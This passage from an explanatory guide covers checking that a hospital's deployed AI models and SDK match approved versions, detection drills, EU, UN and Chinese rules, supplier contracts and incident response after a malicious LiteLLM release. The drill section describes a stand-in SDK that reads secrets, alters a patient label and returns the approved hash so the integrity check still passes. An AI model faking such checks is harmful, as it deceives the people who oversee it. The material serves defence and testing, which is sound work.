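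Not every missed scan injures a patient, because a radiologist still reads it later. If we also assume that the delay causes lasting harm in one case in 50, the evenly spread errors would harm an average of about one patient for every two attacks, while the targeted errors would harm about 11 patients per attack. Reporting only "560 extra errors" would hide this difference.

Detecting the replacement sooner reduces the damage proportionally. Suppose the hospitals send 20 fresh known-answer scans through the viewer every day, and the replacement mislabels 2% of the scans that the genuine viewer labels correctly. Each daily test has a 33% chance of including at least one of those scans. The formula for repeated checks in the section on running models then gives an average detection time of about two and a half days, during which the replacement causes about 100 extra errors instead of 560.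 This works only if the false viewer can't distinguish the test scans from patients' scans.

### Likelihood and severity

A single figure for expected loss doesn't distinguish likely small losses from unlikely large ones, which call for different decisions. A 20% chance of losing £50,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing £10 million both have an expected loss of £10,000 a year. The hospital can pay for the first from its budget, but the second could close a department.

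Averages across organisations have the same problem. Suppose an attack reaches 100 hospitals. Ninety-nine spend £1,000 each to change their keys, and one loses £1 million. The average is about £11,000, which is 11 times what a typical hospital lost and about 1% of the worst loss. It is more useful to report the typical loss, the worst plausible loss and the chance of each.

| Event | Evidence on likelihood | Severity if it happens |
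|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a stolen AI key | A 17% chance that an unpinned daily build would have installed malicious LiteLLM in 2026; the chance that a thief then uses the key is unknown | From $25,000 to nearly $1 million in documented cases, and probably much less in many others |
| A replaced viewer changes urgent labels | Unknown; none of the attacks described earlier changed a medical result | Between 28 and 560 missed urgent scans in the example above |

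If the likelihood is missing or uncertain, the hospital should leave the severity unchanged and look for better evidence. General statistics often don't provide it. For example, a Kaspersky study reported by Business Standard found that nearly one in three organisations had a supply-chain incident in the past year. That category is much broader than a replaced AI SDK, and the effects can range from a brief nuisance to a serious theft, so it would be a serious mistake to use one in three as the chance of the 560 errors.

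### Practising on an isolated copy

A drill can replace some of the assumptions with measurements. The hospital copies the viewer, its SDK and the classifier to a network with no connection to real systems, and adds invented patient records and fake credentials. Engineers then replace the copied SDK with a harmless stand-in, without telling the staff who run the checks when the replacement will happen.

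The stand-in has its own version number and hash. It records the names of the secrets it could have read, without copying their values, and changes one invented patient's label from "urgent" to "routine". It also returns the approved hash whenever the viewer uses it to check the classifier. Engineers remove it at a fixed time, even if nobody has noticed it.

| What to measure | Which part of the estimate it improves |
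|---|---|
| Secrets within the stand-in's reach | The list of permissions and secrets |
| Machines that staff find from the bill of materials, compared with the real number | The number of exposed installations |
| Time until the first alarm | Days until detection |
| Whether the model check still passes | The value of that check against a replaced SDK |
| Whether anyone notices the changed label | The likely number of wrong decisions |

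If staff notice the replacement after four days instead of the assumed 14, the estimated number of wrong decisions falls from 560 to 160. But if the only check is of the classifier's hash, and that check keeps passing, the hospital has no basis for assuming that anyone would notice within 14 days.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of a high detection rate. Staff who detect only 37% of replacements would catch three out of three about 5% of the time, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Ten successes out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since even staff who detect 74% of replacements would catch all ten only about 5% of the time. The drills should also vary, because staff who have seen one stand-in may learn to recognise it without getting better at spotting others.

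## Who must check, and what should follow when a check fails?

Few rules require an organisation to compare its deployed model with the original. But EU and UN rules require companies to protect approved products from tampering and to control changes to them. Some also require a report within hours of an attack.

### High-risk AI in the EU

In July 2026, an amending law postponed the EU AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. The hospital's X-ray classifier would normally belong to the second group because it is a medical device.

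Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article doesn't require anyone to compare hashes or test the deployed model against the approved one. The *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, could use a signed manifest or known-answer tests as part of its evidence of compliance.

The Act also regulates deliberate changes. A change is a *substantial modification* if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If the classifier's maker planned a yearly retraining within fixed accuracy limits and had that plan assessed, a retraining within those limits isn't a substantial modification. But if the hospital quantises the classifier to 4 bits without any such plan,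 and its accuracy falls below the required level, that is probably a substantial modification. The hospital would then take on the provider's legal duties, so it should ask the maker before converting the classifier.

A hospital that only uses the system is a *deployer*. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

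### Reporting a replaced SDK

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must report any severe incident that affects their product's security. This includes an incident, such as the replacement of an SDK, that could let malicious code run in the product or on a user's network.

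| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the incident | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A fuller notification |
| One month after that notification | A final report |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. From December 2027, it will have to protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, check the components it builds in, and keep a software bill of materials.

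The Act has gaps that matter to the hospital. It excludes products under the EU's medical-device rules, which have their own reporting system, so it wouldn't cover an X-ray viewer sold as a medical device. It also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The reporting duties began 40 days before the October attack on LiteLLM, but they applied only if LiteLLM's developer counts as a manufacturer selling in the EU.

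### Identifiers for approved software

Vehicle rules come closest to requiring a comparison of deployed and approved software. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires car makers to have a system for managing software updates. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer can give the software behind each approval an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation concerned. The identifier for steering, which comes under Regulation 79, is R79SWIN. An inspector can read it through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. If an update changes the steering software enough to require a new or extended approval, the identifier must change.

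An identifier alone proves little, because an altered program could display the old one. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to protect identifiers from unauthorised changes, record every software version with data for validating its integrity, and have a way to check that the software on a component matches its identifier. But two cars with the same identifier can run slightly different software, because minor updates don't change the identifier.

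Medical-device rules focus on which changes need fresh approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future changes, the tests for each and the results required. For example, a plan for an X-ray classifier might allow the manufacturer to release a retrained version without fresh approval if it still finds at least 95% of urgent scans in a fixed test. A hospital using this classifier has to update its reference hash and baseline after every planned change.

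### What the Chinese standards ask for

In 2023, China's market regulator, SAMR, published *Information security technology* (GB/T 42888-2023), a national standard for judging how secure machine-learning algorithms are, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. It sets security requirements and assessment methods for algorithms from design to retirement, including deployment and upgrades. Regulators can use it as a reference, but its scope statement doesn't mention comparing deployed models with their originals or replacing SDKs.

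T/CSAS 0030-2025 (四川省网络空间安全协会, *人工智能算法安全评估规范*, 2025) is a newer standard from a cybersecurity association in Sichuan province. It took effect on 29 December 2025 and does not require comparing a deployed model with its original. Its closest requirements cover classifiers and similar models. Operators must encrypt the deployed parameters to prevent tampering and theft, and be able to return to an earlier version. Assessors must verify the digital signature on each update and check that its code is consistent.

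The part on generative models omits the signature check and the encryption of deployed parameters. Instead, it requires full testing of a new version before an update. An assessor who followed the standard literally would therefore check the signature on updates to the hospital's X-ray classifier but not on updates to its summarising model.

The standard compares an original model with a copy to measure how easily someone could steal the original, not to check a deployed model. Assessors train the copy on the original's answers and count how often the two agree. Agreement on at most 5% of test inputs earns the strictest security level. A deployed model that agreed with its original on only 5% of inputs would clearly fail a check.

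The Sichuan standard doesn't mention SDKs by name. An informative annex warns that attackers may tamper with the libraries behind open-source tools. The standard also requires a register of third-party model components with their versions, sources and security fixes, but neither the warning nor the register is a test for a replaced SDK.

*人工智能算法金融应用评价规范* (2021), a standard from China's central bank (中国人民银行), requires financial institutions to assess the security of the open-source frameworks and libraries their algorithms use, and to audit them regularly. Institutions must also record who deployed a model, when, and in what hardware and software environment.

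The central bank's standard also compares a model's performance in training with its performance in use. For a model that sorts cases into two groups, the AUC (the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one) may differ by at most 0.1. A fraud detector with an AUC of 0.90 in training and 0.81 in use would pass, and would also meet the minimum of 0.75 for uses that involve money. A different model with an AUC of 0.88 in use would pass too, so this comparison can reveal a large loss of quality but can't establish that the deployed model is the original.

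### Government and industry advice

Official guidance is more specific about files than most of these rules are. In April 2024, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It recommends hashing every release of a model, archiving an encrypted copy in a tamper-proof place, and storing the hashes and keys separately in a secure vault. It also advises keeping models, parameters, configurations and tests under version control, and repeating the full evaluation before deploying a new version. The guidance isn't binding, but a hospital that follows it will have a verified copy to return to after a failed check.

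The Cloud Security Alliance's newer *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers similar topics. Under this guidance, auditors should verify that developers sign weights, checkpoints and metadata, keep them under version control and validate them before deployment. They should also check for a way to detect unauthorised configuration changes and unexpected model behaviour, and for documents describing what changed since the previous version. The hospital could ask a supplier for the results of such an audit, though an audit shows only that the controls existed at the time.

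### Contract terms on model changes

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the providers need. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds on an open-source SDK therefore has to do more of the checking itself.

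The hospital can also negotiate terms of its own with the company that runs its model. The terms below are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Subject | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| What the model is | The contract names the version, precision, system prompt and filters, and gives the weights' hash if the host can disclose it |
| Planned changes | The host gives 60 days' notice and says which parts will change |
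| Overlap | The old version stays available until the hospital has tested the new one |
| Emergency changes | The host may fix a security flaw immediately but must report the change within 24 hours |
| Evidence | The host keeps configuration records and logs for a year and provides them after a failed check |
| Remedy | The hospital may suspend the service without penalty while the host investigates |

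The notice period should be longer than the hospital's approval process. If the tests take two weeks and the doctors' review takes another four, 30 days' notice would force the hospital to use an unapproved model for 12 days or do without one. A small customer may not be able to get all these terms from a large provider, but it can at least choose a provider that offers fixed versions and announces when it will withdraw them.

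### When a model check fails

Suppose the daily known-answer test on the X-ray classifier fails, and the server also reports the wrong hash. While the engineers investigate, the radiologists can read scans in order of arrival, without relying on the suspect labels. The engineers should take the following steps in order, although they can switch to this fallback sooner if waiting would put patients at risk.

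1. **Preserve the evidence.** The engineers copy the model files, settings, logs and, if possible, the server's memory before they restart anything. The nightly restart recommended earlier would erase traces that exist only in memory, so they have to suspend it. With a remote service, they save the full requests and responses, including times, request numbers and any log probabilities.

2. **Repeat the check by an independent method.** They hash the copied files on a separate, trusted computer. If the original alarm came from a statistical test, they use a different kind of test.

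3. **Rule out innocent causes.** They look for an approved update, a new graphics driver, a different GPU, a changed template or a mistake in the baseline. An innocent cause doesn't always make the model safe to use. If a well-meant update lowered the number of urgent scans that the classifier finds, patients face the same danger as they would after an attack.

4. **Fall back to a verified copy.** They load the archived reference model on a clean machine, check its signature and version, and run the known-answer scans. They shouldn't restore the latest backup without checking it, because it may contain the altered model. A hospital that uses a closed model has no copy to restore, so it needs another approved service or a manual procedure.

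5. **Review decisions made since the last good check.** If the previous test passed at 2 a.m. on Monday, the classifier has since sorted 720 scans, at 30 an hour. The engineers run them all through the verified copy, and a radiologist immediately reads any that change from "routine" to "urgent".

The last good check has to be one that would have detected this change. As calculated earlier, a test with 20 fresh scans has only an 18% chance of detecting a change that affects one scan in a hundred. Such a change would pass 15 of these tests in a row about 5% of the time. If the hospital relied on these tests alone, it would have to review about 10,800 scans, covering 15 days, instead of 720. A daily hash of the weights in memory would justify the shorter review if altered weights caused the failure and the intruder couldn't falsify the hash.

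Reviewing the summarising model's work takes longer, because a different summary isn't necessarily a wrong one. The hospital could start with summaries that influenced treatment and have a doctor compare them with the original reports. This is possible only if the hospital saved the summaries.

### When an SDK has been replaced

Suppose the hospital finds that the gateway behind its discharge-letter app installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. Uninstalling the package isn't enough because, according to Help Net Security, the versions from March also contained a program for installing further malware. The security company Sonatype advised affected organisations to remove the package, replace every credential it might have exposed and search for anything the attackers had left behind. It said that rebuilding from a known clean state may often be safest.

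The engineers isolate the gateway and the build machine from the network, but leave them running until someone has copied their memory and logs. They also stop automatic builds and block the malicious version in the hospital's own package store, which could otherwise keep distributing it after the public registry has deleted it. Meanwhile, doctors write discharge letters by hand.

They rebuild from a clean state, reinstalling the operating system and software from verified sources and pinning the SDK to a version that predates the attack or that its developer has confirmed as clean. They shouldn't put any new passwords or keys on the old machines.

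**All exposed credentials should be revoked together.** Revoking a credential makes the service that issued it stop accepting it. Deleting the file that contained the credential doesn't revoke it, so the key that LiteLLM published in May 2026 still worked in October. Trying the old key after the clean-up in May would have revealed the mistake in seconds.

Replacing credentials one at a time can also fail. Aqua took a few days to replace its credentials after a theft it disclosed on 1 March 2026, and later confirmed that incomplete containment of that theft led to the attack on its Trivy scanner.

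A thief could exploit such a delay. Suppose a thief has the hospital's AI key, its database password and a token that can read its password store. Staff replace the AI key on Monday, the database password on Tuesday and the token on Wednesday. On Tuesday evening, the thief uses the old token to read the new key and the new password. Although staff have replaced all three credentials by Wednesday, the thief still has a working AI key and database password.

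To avoid this, the engineers make a full list first, then revoke everything on it at once, even if that interrupts the service. Martin reports that after the October attack, LiteLLM told users to change every password and key that the affected computer could reach, which includes many more than the keys stored in LiteLLM's own settings. If the hospital can't revoke everything at once, it should start with credentials that can read or create others. It should also end active logins, delete any accounts or keys that the attacker created, and then confirm that the old credentials no longer work.

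The hospital notifies its AI providers so they can watch for misuse. It also notifies the SDK's developer, if the developer doesn't already know. If the attacker may have copied patients' data, EU data-protection law requires the hospital to inform the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put those patients at risk. If the risk is high, the hospital must also tell the patients. The deadlines apply even if the investigation is incomplete, so the first report can include estimates that the hospital corrects later.

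The engineers check every program that includes the SDK and any software image built while the malicious version was available. They compare each installed copy with the clean release, then test the whole app with fictional patients before reconnecting it. Because the malicious SDK could have changed answers, the hospital also reviews all letters written through it since it was installed.

### Who does what

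The work involves four roles. The table combines the legal duties described above with sensible practice, and a contract can divide the work differently.

| Role | Before a failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model or SDK | Signs releases, publishes hashes and protects its publishing credentials | Withdraws the bad release, revokes credentials, warns users and reports the incident where the law requires it |
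| Host that runs the model | Serves the agreed version and records every change | Preserves logs, explains the difference and restores the agreed version |
| Integrator that builds the product | Pins and verifies components, lists them and tests the complete product | Rebuilds the product, warns customers and files any report required of a manufacturer |
| User, such as the hospital | Keeps a baseline, runs checks and prepares a fallback | Stops relying on the system, reviews past decisions and reports breaches of patients' data |

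One organisation can have several roles. The hospital is the host of its X-ray classifier, the integrator of its discharge-letter app and a user of both. It should name a person for each task in advance, including someone with the authority to switch off the classifier at any hour.
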